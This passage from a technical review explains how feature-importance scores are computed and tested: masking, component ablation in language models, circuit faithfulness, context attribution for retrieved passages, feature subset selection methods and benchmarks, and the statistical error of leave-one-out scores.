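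Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, despite its name, low. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability that a review containing "brilliant" and "moving" is positive. If the probability is 93% with "brilliant" alone, the word's sufficiency is 0.02, which is excellent. If the probability is 94% with "brilliant" deleted, because "moving" is still there, its comprehensiveness is 0.01, which is poor.

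Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, averaged each measure over several sizes of explanation, from 5% to 50% of the words. They also searched directly for the sets of words with the best scores. Only their search method consistently beat a random search that used the same amount of computation, so the sets chosen using popular importance scores are often not the best ones.

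Both measures use shortened texts, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker and colleagues had objected that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether performance falls because information was lost or because the inputs are unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues find this argument incomplete because, for one fixed model, any change in the prediction is clearly caused by the analyst's change to the input.

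Their own objection starts from readers' assumption that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and the analyst "removes" a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. That symbol did not appear in training for the task, so the model's output for it depends largely on the starting parameters and training settings. Every importance score then compares the model's output for a word with this nearly arbitrary output.

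Retraining on the shortened texts would make them familiar to the model, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) argues against it. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one the analyst wants to explain. It can also leak the correct answer, because the choice of which words to remove may depend on that answer. The same leak might have raised some of the accuracy figures for retrained image models.

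The alternative is to train the model from the start to accept masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed. This made their models more robust to shortened texts and drastically changed the two measures, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had strongly affected the usual values. Madsen and colleagues left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. They then masked the most important words in stages and recalculated the importance scores after each stage, because a word may become important only after its substitute is masked.

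Across 16 data sets, Madsen and colleagues found that scores from masking words were generally more faithful than scores from gradients. An analyst can use their method to test a particular model on a single text without retraining. However, the developer has to train that model for masking beforehand, so the analyst can't use the method to explain an ordinary model already in service.

### Ablating internal components

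Ablation means running a trained network with one component disabled and measuring how its output changes. The component may be a single neuron, a whole layer or an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. Later layers still need a number from the disabled component, so the analyst has to supply one:

- zero
- the component's mean value over a data set
- a resampled value, taken from a randomly chosen other input
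- an optimal value, the constant that changes the network's output least on average.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since a network has no reason to treat it as neutral. Two small examples show how much the choice matters. The table gives the average squared change in the output when the analyst ablates a normally distributed component A with variance 1:

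| Network's output | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a mean of 5 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A², with a mean of 0 for A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In the second row, the optimal replacement is 1 (or −1) because it makes the output 1, the average of A². Replacing A with its mean would make the output zero, a poor guess for a quantity that is never negative.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two effects of replacing a component's value. Deletion removes the information the component supplied. Spoofing gives later layers false information, for example by making one input look like another. All four replacements delete the same information, so any model loss above that of the optimal value comes from spoofing.

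The study measured these effects in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 11% of that from zero ablation, so most of a typical zero-ablation score was spoofing. However, the analyst has to search for the optimal value separately for each component and task.

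The choice of replacement value sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how a model learns "off-by-one addition", in which every sum is one too high. Ablating certain attention heads always returned the model to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value specific to each example.

### Keeping only a circuit

A circuit is a small set of components that supposedly performs a task. To test whether it suffices, researchers ablate everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation and defines

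faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing)),

where m is the network's score on the task with only the named components intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. To test whether the network needs the circuit, researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest, which should score no better than m(nothing).

Keeping only a circuit is usually a harsher test than removing it, because the analyst replaces most of the network at once. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only the circuit preserved 33% of the model's predictions when the other components were set to zero, but only 3% when they were given resampled values. When the same circuit was removed, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven points. The circuit was necessary for the model's predictions but not sufficient to produce them.

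A circuit can thus look much better or worse depending on the replacement. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that resampling was a much harder test for its circuits than mean ablation. It defends mean ablation because the resulting circuits are more complete, but acknowledges that averages can put a network into unfamiliar states and remove variation that it uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling and also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets, which is a useful minimum standard for any choice of replacement.

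### Backup components

Removing one network component can look harmless when a backup does the same job, just as removing a duplicated feature can. But a tabular model must be retrained to use the duplicate, while a network's later components can respond to the missing signal immediately.

GPT-2-small has such backups for completing sentences with a name. Three of its 144 attention heads, the name movers, normally copy the correct name into the answer. When researchers ablate them, backup heads copy the name instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether ablation scores can identify the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. When each head is ablated alone, a random backup scores higher than a random other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their scores grow once the name movers are ablated raises the figure to 94%.

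*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) objects that some apparent backups are counterweights, which already oppose the main component in the intact network. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. When the main head is ablated, the counterweight stops subtracting, so the total falls to 0. That is a fall of 2 instead of 3, although no backup has switched on.

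Both effects can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten heads that Pythia-410M, another small language model, uses to retrieve information from the text. As the removals continue, backup heads contribute more, while heads that had been suppressing copied words almost stop doing so. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds compensation in an image model too. It removes blocks singly, in pairs and in groups, compares the results with random disturbances of the same size, and concludes that the compensation depends on what the missing blocks computed.

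### What a unit carries and what the network uses

An analyst can record a unit's values instead of ablating it, and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the target from those values. When that unit is the probe's only input, the probe's improvement over a constant guess is the unit's single-variable score. The probe shows what information the unit carries, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

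Suppose that a network perfectly answers a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely. The table compares a probe with ablation for four kinds of unit:

| Unit | Accuracy of a probe on this unit | Network's accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| the only unit that holds the answer | 100% | 50% |
| holds the answer, but no later layer reads it | 100% | 100% |
| one of two copies, either of which is enough | 100% | 100% |
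| one of two random bits whose exclusive-or is the answer | 50% | 50% |

Ablating one unit alone can't show whether the unit is unused or has a backup. The probe can't either, since the unit holds the answer in either case. To find out, the analyst has to ablate the possible backup as well. The last row shows the opposite error, in which the probe finds nothing in a unit that the network needs.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how flexible the probe is. As with Y = X² earlier, a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. But a flexible probe with many units as inputs may learn the task itself, and then high accuracy doesn't show much about how the network organises its information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes a common safeguard, the control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random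 labels. If the probe does almost as well on random labels, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

### Scoring passages in a language model's context

Language models often answer questions using passages that a search system has placed in the prompt. Context attribution asks which of these passages influenced the answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use the leave-one-out score

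score of passage i = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except i),

where p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removing the passage halves this probability. The analyst does not retrain the model. A prompt with one passage missing is still ordinary text, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs is probably smaller here than with masked words or pixels.

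Scoring 100 passages takes 101 runs of the model. Liu and colleagues save about half the computation by reusing results for the part of the prompt before the removed passage. They also score whole paragraphs first and then examine sentences only in the highest-scoring ones, and they use a small model to approximate a large one. Together these shortcuts can make the scoring more than 300 times faster.

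*ContextCite* (2024) instead removes random subsets of the passages. It then fits a lasso regression that predicts the answer's probability, on a logit scale, based on which passages were present (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025). Each passage's weight roughly reflects its average effect across many subsets, so it is more like a Shapley value than a leave-one-out score.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show how to estimate the leave-one-out effect of every word or word fragment in a prompt. To keep the error proportional to ε, their method needs on the order of

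√(log(1/ε)) / ε

runs, however long the prompt is. Halving the error therefore slightly more than doubles the work. They prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires stability, which means that the higher-order effects of partly masking the prompt have to shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in a small Llama model, but larger models may differ.

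The alternative is to give the model one passage at a time. *PICASO* (2025) calls this "leave-one-in" and tests it against leave-one-out on finding the passage that answers a question. Leave-one-in had a precision of 0.699. Leave-one-out had a precision of 0.690 with the passages placed one after another in the prompt, and 0.732 when they were combined in a way that reduces the effect of their order. Reducing the effect of order therefore changed precision more than switching between the two scores did.

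Duplicate passages can hide each other's importance, as duplicate features do. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that the model's memory can act as another duplicate. A passage that correctly supports the answer can score near zero because the model learned the same fact in training.

Trinh and colleagues test passage rankings both by keeping only the top-ranked passages and by removing them. In one test with Llama 3 8B, keeping only the passage that the TokenShapley method ranked first recovered 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage lost only 6% of the gain, since other passages could supply much of the same information. They also fine-tuned the model on some of the relevant facts and ranked the same passages again. For all four methods they tested, the new rankings agreed only moderately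 with the old ones.

A low score therefore can't establish that an answer came from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test where answers come from by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere in the passages and asking the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the changed fact and relied on memory if it repeats the original. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from memory still cited a passage.

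Leave-one-out scores separated the two kinds of answer only weakly, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed date with and without the passages separated them better, averaging 0.79. But this comparison mostly shows what the model could already answer without the passages. Abbas and colleagues found 220 cases in which one model could produce the original date without any passages. When given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of these cases.

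## From scores to a chosen subset of features

Importance scores rate features one at a time, but a clinic that can afford only five tests has to choose a set. In the earlier simulation by Au and colleagues, an analyst who keeps the two groups with the highest single-variable scores chooses groups 1 and 2, which are near-copies of each other, and drops group 3. An analyst who deletes every group with a leave-one-out score near zero drops both copies and keeps only group 3, which explains 1 of the 5 available units of variance.

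Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, distinguish finding all the relevant variables from finding a set that predicts well. A set that predicts well may leave out many relevant variables because the variables it includes already supply the same information.

The task is to find the set S of at most k features with the highest predictive value v(S). There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features from 100, so analysts can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Wrapper methods train the analyst's chosen learner on each candidate set and compare the results. Filter methods use statistics such as correlation or mutual information and don't involve the learner. Embedded methods, such as the lasso, select features during training.

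### Useless alone, useful together

Guyon and Elisseeff use small two-class examples to show what a ranking of single variables can miss. In one, the class means are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each variable has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. On either variable alone, the classes are 2 standard deviations apart. With the best weighted sum of both variables, the distance depends on their correlation ρ within each class:

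separation = 2·√(2/(1 + ρ)).

| Correlation within each class | One variable | Both variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| −0.9 | 2.00 | 8.94 |

The single-variable scores are the same in all three rows, so they can't show whether adding the second variable helps. Even with ρ = 0, when the two variables seem redundant, averaging them cancels some of the noise.

In another example, the class means differ on the first variable but not on the second, so the second is useless alone. But if the two are correlated at 0.8 within each class, adding the second increases the separation from 2 to 3.33, because it helps the model estimate the noise in the first. Guyon and Elisseeff also include an exclusive-or example, in which screening by single-variable scores would discard both.

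### Forward selection

Forward selection builds a set one feature at a time:

1. Start with no features.
2. For each feature not yet chosen, train a model on the chosen features plus that one, and measure its loss on data not used for training.
3. Add the feature that gives the lowest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has k features or no addition helps.

If S is the set chosen so far, each round ranks the remaining features by

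gain from j = v(S with j) − v(S).

In the first round the chosen set S is empty, so the gain is the single-variable score. In later rounds, the gain is only what a feature adds to those already chosen. In the simulation by Au and colleagues, the first round picks group 1 or group 2. In the second round, the other copy adds almost nothing and group 3 adds 1 unit, so the method selects the best pair. Choosing 10 features from 100 this way takes 955 training runs.

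Forward selection never reconsiders a choice. Guyon and Elisseeff illustrate the danger with three variables, one of which is the best alone but isn't in the best pair. For a numerical version, let A and B be independent standard normal features, and let

Y = A + B + noise,

T = A + B + measurement error,

where the measurement error has variance 1. T explains 1.33 units of variance alone, while A and B explain 1.00 each. Forward selection therefore starts with T and then adds A or B, for a total of 1.50. A and B together explain 2.00.

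### Backward elimination

Backward elimination, the earlier remedy for masking, removes the feature with the lowest leave-one-out score and recomputes the other scores before the next removal. In the example above, T scores 0 because A and B make it unnecessary, while A and B score 0.50 each, so the analyst removes T and keeps the best pair. But if the analyst can then keep only one feature, the choice is between A and B, each worth 1.00, because T, worth 1.33, is already gone. Guyon and Elisseeff make the same point about their example.

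Choosing 10 features from 100 this way takes about five times as many training runs as forward selection, most of them on large sets. When scores tie, the choice of which feature to remove can also lead to very different results. In the earlier questionnaire example, with ten independent features and a column for their total, all eleven leave-one-out scores are zero. Removing the total first makes all ten other columns necessary, whereas removing one of the ten first leaves the other nine unnecessary, so elimination can continue until only the total remains. Forward selection would pick the total in its first round and stop.

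### An exclusive-or pair and a weak predictor

The two procedures can also end with completely different sets. Let X1, X2 and X4 be independent fair bits, and let Y be the exclusive-or of X1 and X2. Let X3 be a noisy copy of Y that is correct in 75% of cases, whatever the values of the other features. X4 is irrelevant. The gains and losses in bits are:

| Feature | Forward, round 1 | Forward, round 2 (X3 chosen) | Backward, from all four | Backward, from X1 and X2 |
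|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| X3 | 0.19 | – | 0 | – |
| X4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Forward selection chooses X3 first. X1 and X2 are useful only together, so adding any one feature to X3 doesn't help, and the search stops with 0.19 bits and 75% accuracy. Backward elimination removes X3 and X4 without losing any information about Y, and keeps X1 and X2, which determine Y completely.

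This assumes the analyst knows v exactly. With few cases and many irrelevant columns, the full model may fail to learn the exclusive-or, and backward elimination could then discard the pair too.

### Best-first search

Best-first search, in the technical sense, can recover from a bad choice by going back to a set it had passed over. It shares only its name with best-first scoring. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, apply it as follows:

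1. Put the starting set, usually the empty one, in a queue.
2. Take the set with the highest estimated accuracy out of the queue.
3. Evaluate every new set that differs from it by one added or removed feature, and put these sets in the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until five rounds in a row bring no improvement of more than 0.1 percentage points.
5. Return the best set found.

They estimate accuracy by cross-validation and subtract 0.1 percentage points per feature, so that the smaller of two equally accurate sets scores higher. In the exclusive-or example, the search first selects X3, which gives 75% accuracy. No second feature improves on this, so ordinary forward selection would stop, but this search continues. It soon expands the set of X3 and X1, where adding X2 gives 100% accuracy, and it can then drop X3.

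Kohavi and John compare best-first search with hill climbing, which stops when no single change helps. One of their artificial data sets, Corral, has four features that determine the class through the rule "(A0 and A1) or (B0 and B1)". It also has an irrelevant feature and one that matches the class in 75% of cases. With ID3, a decision-tree learner, hill climbing chose only the 75% feature. Best-first search found the four features in the rule and reached 100% accuracy. ID3 also reached 100% with all six features, so selecting features by hill climbing lowered its accuracy.

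In another data set, the class is 1 when at least three of seven bits are 1, and three further bits are irrelevant. Best-first search from the empty set chose no features and got 77% accuracy by always predicting the more common class. It found the seven relevant bits only when Kohavi and John let it continue through 29 rounds without improvement instead of the usual five. When it started from all ten features, it found them with the limit of five.

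This failure is partly due to measuring performance by accuracy. If one relevant bit is 0, the class is still 1 in 66% of cases, so the best guess doesn't change and accuracy doesn't improve. No combination of values makes 0 the better guess until at least three of the bits are known. But each relevant bit carries about 0.06 bits of information about the class, so with enough data a forward search using cross-entropy would have found a gain in its first round.

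ID3's average accuracy across all 14 data sets was as follows:

| How the features were chosen | Eight real data sets | Six artificial data sets |
|---|---|---|
| all features | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| hill climbing from the empty set | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| best-first search from the empty set | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| best-first search from the full set | 85.4% | 92.4% |

To make searching from the full set practical, Kohavi and John also let the search combine several promising changes in one step. Better searching helped greatly on the artificial data, where five of the six data sets involve complex interactions, but not on the real data. Guyon and Elisseeff report that a coarse search can do better than a thorough one, which is more likely to pick a set that looks good by chance.

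### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John also define two degrees of relevance:

- A feature is strongly relevant if Y depends on it given all the other features.
- A feature is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant, but Y depends on it given some smaller set of the others, possibly the empty set.
- A feature is irrelevant if it is neither.

If both scores use cross-entropy and the best possible predictors, a feature's leave-one-out score is positive exactly when the feature is strongly relevant. A positive single-variable score shows that the feature is relevant, but not whether it is strongly or weakly relevant. A feature with a zero single-variable score may still be relevant.

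Kohavi and John's main example has five yes-or-no features. X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, and Y is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2. The scores in bits are:

| Feature | Relevance | Alone | On removal | Shapley value | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | strong | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| X2 and X4 | weak | 0 | 0 | 0.17 each | 1 each |
| X3 and X5 | irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

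X2 and X3 score zero both alone and on removal, although a model needs either X2 or X4 and never needs X3. So even together, the two basic scores can't always separate weakly relevant features from irrelevant ones. The Shapley value and the largest gain can, because they also cover the sets in between, but neither can in general separate strongly relevant features from weakly relevant ones.

Even a strongly relevant feature may not belong in the best set for a particular learner. Kohavi and John consider the rule "(X1 and X2) or X3" for three independent fair bits and a learner that can only join conditions with "and". All three features are strongly relevant, but the learner's best model uses X3 alone and is right in 87.5% of cases. Conversely, a feature that a perfect predictor doesn't need can help a particular learner. On Corral, the four features in the rule are enough for perfect prediction,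 but naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, can't represent the rule. It scored 90.6% with the 75% feature and 87.5% without it.

### The Markov boundary

A Markov blanket of the target Y is a set of features that, once known, makes Y independent of the remaining features. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket from which no feature can be removed without losing information about Y.

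Kohavi and John's example has two boundaries, {X1, X2} and {X1, X4}. Both contain X1 because every blanket must include every strongly relevant feature. If a blanket left one out, the other features would include the whole blanket, so the missing feature could add nothing to them and would not be strongly relevant.

If every combination of feature values can occur, the only boundary is the set of all strongly relevant features. An analyst could then find it by keeping every feature with a positive population leave-one-out score under cross-entropy. In the earlier chain from X1 through X2 and X3 to Y, this keeps only X3. The rule fails for exact copies, as in the earlier duplicated-bit example, where either feature alone is a boundary but neither is strongly relevant.

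Backward elimination works even when some features are copies of others. If the analyst knows v exactly under cross-entropy and at each step drops only a feature whose removal leaves v unchanged, the remaining features always form a Markov boundary, though not necessarily the smallest one. In the questionnaire example, the total alone is one Markov boundary, and the ten separate columns together are another.

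### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

Hanchuan Peng, Fuhui Long and Chris Ding proposed a cheaper method in 2005, minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection, or mRMR. Of the 33 surveys, benchmarks and related papers that the team behind *SelectArena* reviewed, 12 mention mRMR, more than any other method. The procedure works forwards and picks the feature with the highest

score of j = I(j; Y) − average of I(j; k) over the features k already chosen.

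The first term is relevance, the single-variable score under cross-entropy. The second is redundancy, the information that j shares with the chosen features. Each term involves only two variables, so an analyst can estimate it from fairly little data without training a model.

The penalty is crude, however. It counts everything that two features share, whether or not it concerns the target, and the score has no term for joint information. The running example shows the effect. Suppose X1 is already chosen and the noise variance is 1. The values for the next candidate, in bits, are:

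| Candidate | Relevance | Redundancy | mRMR score | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2, with r = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| X2, with r = −0.8 | 0.02 | 0.74 | −0.72 | 0.22 |
| a column of independent noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X2 adds the same amount in the first two rows. But when r is −0.8, mRMR ranks X2 below a column of noise because it penalizes X2 for its strong correlation with X1, even though that correlation makes X2 useful.

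### Selection by conditional mutual information

The last column of the table is the conditional mutual information I(Y; j | features already chosen). Selecting features by this quantity is forward selection under cross-entropy, without training a model for each candidate. Wollstadt and colleagues define relevancy as this quantity and add features until no remaining feature contributes a statistically significant amount of information. They then repeatedly test the weakest chosen feature and remove it if the others have made it unnecessary.

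The first round of a search that starts from the empty set still considers each feature alone. In one experiment, each case is a point on one of two nested spheres, and the target is which sphere it lies on. None of the three coordinates was significantly informative alone, although each was informative when at least one other was known. A search that stops when no single feature helps would therefore select none of the coordinates.

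Conditional mutual information is also hard to estimate once the chosen set grows. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations of values, and a small data set may contain few or no cases of most of them. The joint mutual information criterion, or JMI, is a compromise. It scores a candidate by adding up the information that it provides about Y when paired with each chosen feature in turn:

score of j = sum of I(Y; j and k) over the features k already chosen.

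This ranks candidates in the same order as the average of I(Y; j | k), so JMI can detect one half of an exclusive-or pair once the other half is in the set. In the running example, once X1 is chosen, JMI counts the full 0.22 bits for X2. It still misses information that appears only when three or more features are known together. *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) concludes that JMI offers the best balance of accuracy, stability and flexibility when data are scarce.

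### SelectArena

*SelectArena*, published in October 2026, compares 15 feature selection methods, including random choice, on 71 real data sets with between 10 and 22,215 features. Each method has up to an hour to choose a set of a given size, and the benchmark uses five sizes per data set. Five kinds of model, from linear regression to a pretrained model for tables, then make predictions from the chosen features.

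Two of the methods, the F-test and the mutual information filter, are forms of best-first scoring. For numerical targets, the F-test ranks features by the size of their correlation with the target. For classes, it compares variation between classes with variation within them. The mutual information filter also detects nonlinear relationships. Leave-one-out removal scores every feature once, and the benchmark keeps the features with the highest scores.

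The table shows some of the results. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, summarises how often a method beats the others, with random choice fixed at 1,000. A method with a 150-point lead over another beats it about 70% of the time. Stability measures how similar the chosen sets are when the data are resampled, from about 0 for random choice to 1 for identical sets. For the last column, the researchers added half as many noise features as there were original features and measured what share of the chosen features were original.

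| Method | Elo rating | Seconds per 1,000 features | Stability | Original features chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random forest split scores | 1,306 | 45 | 0.54 | 77% |
| mutual information | 1,246 | 51 | 0.65 | 88% |
| F-test | 1,227 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 92% |
| mRMR | 1,192 | 57 | 0.59 | 75% |
| forward selection | 1,177 | 27,903 | 0.28 | 78% |
| backward elimination | 1,167 | 27,019 | 0.24 | 73% |
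| leave-one-out | 1,150 | 6,305 | 0.17 | 73% |
| random choice | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.00 | 68% |

Mutual information ranked fourth by Elo rating, the F-test fifth, and leave-one-out removal 13th, ahead of only random choice and a method that ignores the target. Leave-one-out removal's rating implies that it would lose to the F-test about 61% of the time. When the researchers compared average ranks across data sets, leave-one-out removal was significantly worse than random forest split scores and two other methods, but not significantly worse than the F-test or mutual information.

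The time limit disadvantaged the slow methods. Forward selection and backward elimination each ran out of time in nearly half of their runs, and the benchmark usually completed or trimmed their sets at random. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the searches would do with more computation. Leave-one-out removal exceeded the limit in 23.5% of runs but needed random features in only 7.5%, so the limit probably explains only part of its poor result. Masking is a likely cause of the rest. In a table of thousands of correlated genes, almost every leave-one-out score is close to zero, and chance differences between fitted models can determine which features rank highest. The method's very low stability is consistent with this explanation.

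The researchers recommend methods based on decision trees when predictive performance matters most, and the F-test when the aim is interpretation. They call the F-test the most balanced choice overall, though no method was best on every measure. They favour it for interpretation because its choices are stable and it rejects noise, but neither criterion penalises duplicates. A method that chose the same five near-copies of one measurement every time would be perfectly stable, and all five would count as original features rather than noise. The noise columns are also independent of everything else in the table, which makes them easier to reject than a proxy.

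Duplicate features do the most harm when only a few features can be selected. The smallest sets in *SelectArena* average about five features and the largest about 345. A single decision tree, which scores later splits within the groups created by earlier ones, ranked better on the smaller sets, while the F-test ranked better on the larger ones.

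## How accurately the scores can be estimated

Leave-one-out removal had low stability in *SelectArena*, which suggests that much of each score came from the particular sample and fitted models rather than from the features.

### Where the error comes from

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, break down the error of a leave-one-out score for feature j:

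estimated score − population score = (excess risk of the model without j) − (excess risk of the full model) + test-set error.

A trained model's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest achievable risk. In the first run of the earlier mlr-org tutorial, the full network's excess risk made every score too low.

Test-set error comes from averaging the losses over a limited number of cases, and it remains even if both models are perfect. In the running example with r = 0.8, removing X1 raises the loss on a single case by 0.36 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.30. With 100 test cases, the standard error is 0.13, more than a third of the score. The single-variable score of 3.24 has a standard error of 0.62, or about a fifth of the score. Leave-one-out removal needs about 3.6 times as many test cases as single-variable scoring for the same relative precision.

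Stronger correlation makes the score harder to estimate accurately because the score shrinks faster than its standard error. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the score, an analyst needs about 1,300 test cases when r = 0.8 and about 20,000 when r = 0.99.

Excess risk can come from an inflexible learner, limited training data, unsuitable settings or random choices in training, such as a neural network's starting parameters. Averaging many models reduces the errors from limited data and random choices, but it can't make a linear learner fit a curve.

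### A simulation with known importances

In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen published a simulation study in which they knew the population importance of every feature. They compared six learners:

- TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, which are tabular foundation models. These are pretrained networks that take the labelled training cases as part of their input and predict new cases without changing their parameters. Refitting them only means deleting columns from that input.
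- XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which build boosted trees. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
- the elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

The 48 scenarios combine two training-set sizes (200 and 1,000 cases), two numbers of features (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four kinds of relationship. In the linear kind, the target is a sum of features plus noise. In the threshold kind, a feature contributes only when it is positive. The nonlinear kind mixes linear terms with squares, sines and absolute values, and the pure interaction kind sums products of pairs of features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran each scenario 50 times, with 2,000 new test cases each time.

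Six in ten features are useless. Some of the others come in redundant pairs, whose average affects the target, and some are proxies for a feature in the equation. In the linear scenarios with a correlation of 0.9, each member of a redundant pair has a population score of 0.90 when scored alone and 0.05 when removed.

To judge each learner, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen took its highest-scoring features, as many as truly have positive importance, and measured what share of them were correct. This share is the F1 score. Random picks of single variables would score between 0.3 and 0.4. They also measured how well the estimated order of the features matched the true order, leaving out the useless ones. The results for the nonlinear scenarios were:

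| Learner | Single-variable: F1 | Single-variable: rank correlation | Leave-one-out: F1 | Leave-one-out: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.896 | 0.809 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.823 |
| CatBoost | 0.845 | 0.868 | 0.908 | 0.779 |
| LightGBM | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.907 | 0.743 |
| XGBoost | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.903 | 0.754 |
| elastic net | 0.549 | −0.028 | 0.517 | 0.210 |

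The foundation models were clearly better than the boosted trees at single-variable scoring. In leave-one-out removal, they ordered the features somewhat better but were no better at finding the important ones. The elastic net failed at both kinds of scoring because it can't represent curved relationships. But in the linear scenarios, it did at least as well as any other learner, with F1 scores above 0.99 for both.

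In the pure interaction scenarios, every population single-variable score is zero, so any nonzero estimate is an error. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen added up the absolute values of the estimates and divided the total by the variance of the target. The result was 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 for TabICLv2, compared with 1.7 for CatBoost, 2.1 for LightGBM and 6.5 for XGBoost. Many of the boosted trees' false scores were probably negative because of overfitting. The elastic net's result was 0.007, but only because it found almost nothing in these scenarios by any method.

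Leave-one-out removal can detect these interactions. Its F1 scores were about 0.82 for both foundation models and between 0.79 and 0.83 for the boosted trees. The foundation models estimated the relative sizes of the scores more accurately, with about half to two thirds of the boosted trees' typical error. But in one difficult scenario, with 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, the F1 scores were 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2, while the boosted trees averaged 0.75.

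Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that reusing the boosted-tree models' settings may explain some of the foundation models' advantage. The boosted-tree models had the same number of trees whether they used one feature or all of them, while the foundation models had no settings to tune.

The pattern of results fits this explanation. The foundation models' advantage was largest in single-variable scoring, where the refits differ most from the problem used for tuning, and it was larger there with 50 features than with 10. It was smaller in leave-one-out removal, where only one feature is missing. For SAGE, which needs no refitting, the learners were about equal, although Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested it only with 10 features. Tuning the boosted trees separately for each single feature would show how much of the gap remains. Without that test, the study is good evidence that foundation models give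 accurate scores without tuning, but weaker evidence that boosted trees can't give accurate scores.

### Why a score of zero is hard to test

Analysts often want to know whether a feature's population leave-one-out score is above zero. They usually use sample splitting, training models with and without the feature on one part of the data and comparing their losses on the rest. The average difference, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a 95% confidence interval.

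This works for the difference between the two fitted models, which is what Lei and colleagues set out to measure. It can fail for the population score when that score is zero. In that case, two perfectly trained models would make identical predictions, so all the variation in the estimate comes from imperfect training.

A linear example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a feature with variance 1 is useless and independent of the other features. With n training cases and noise variance σ², least squares gives it a small coefficient b, typically about σ/√n in size. On new cases, this coefficient raises the full model's risk by b², so the difference between the fitted models is −b² instead of zero. With m test cases, the standard error is about 2σ|b|/√m. Dividing b² by this standard error gives

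distance from zero, in standard errors = |b|·√m / (2σ).

A larger test set makes the interval narrower, but its centre stays near −b². The 95% interval therefore misses the true value of zero more often, about 8% of the time when the test set is as large as the training set, 17% when it is four times as large, and 70% when it is 100 times as large. In this example the error makes a useless feature look harmful, but with other learners it can make one look useful. The noise columns in the mlr-org tutorial had clearly positive scores in one run.

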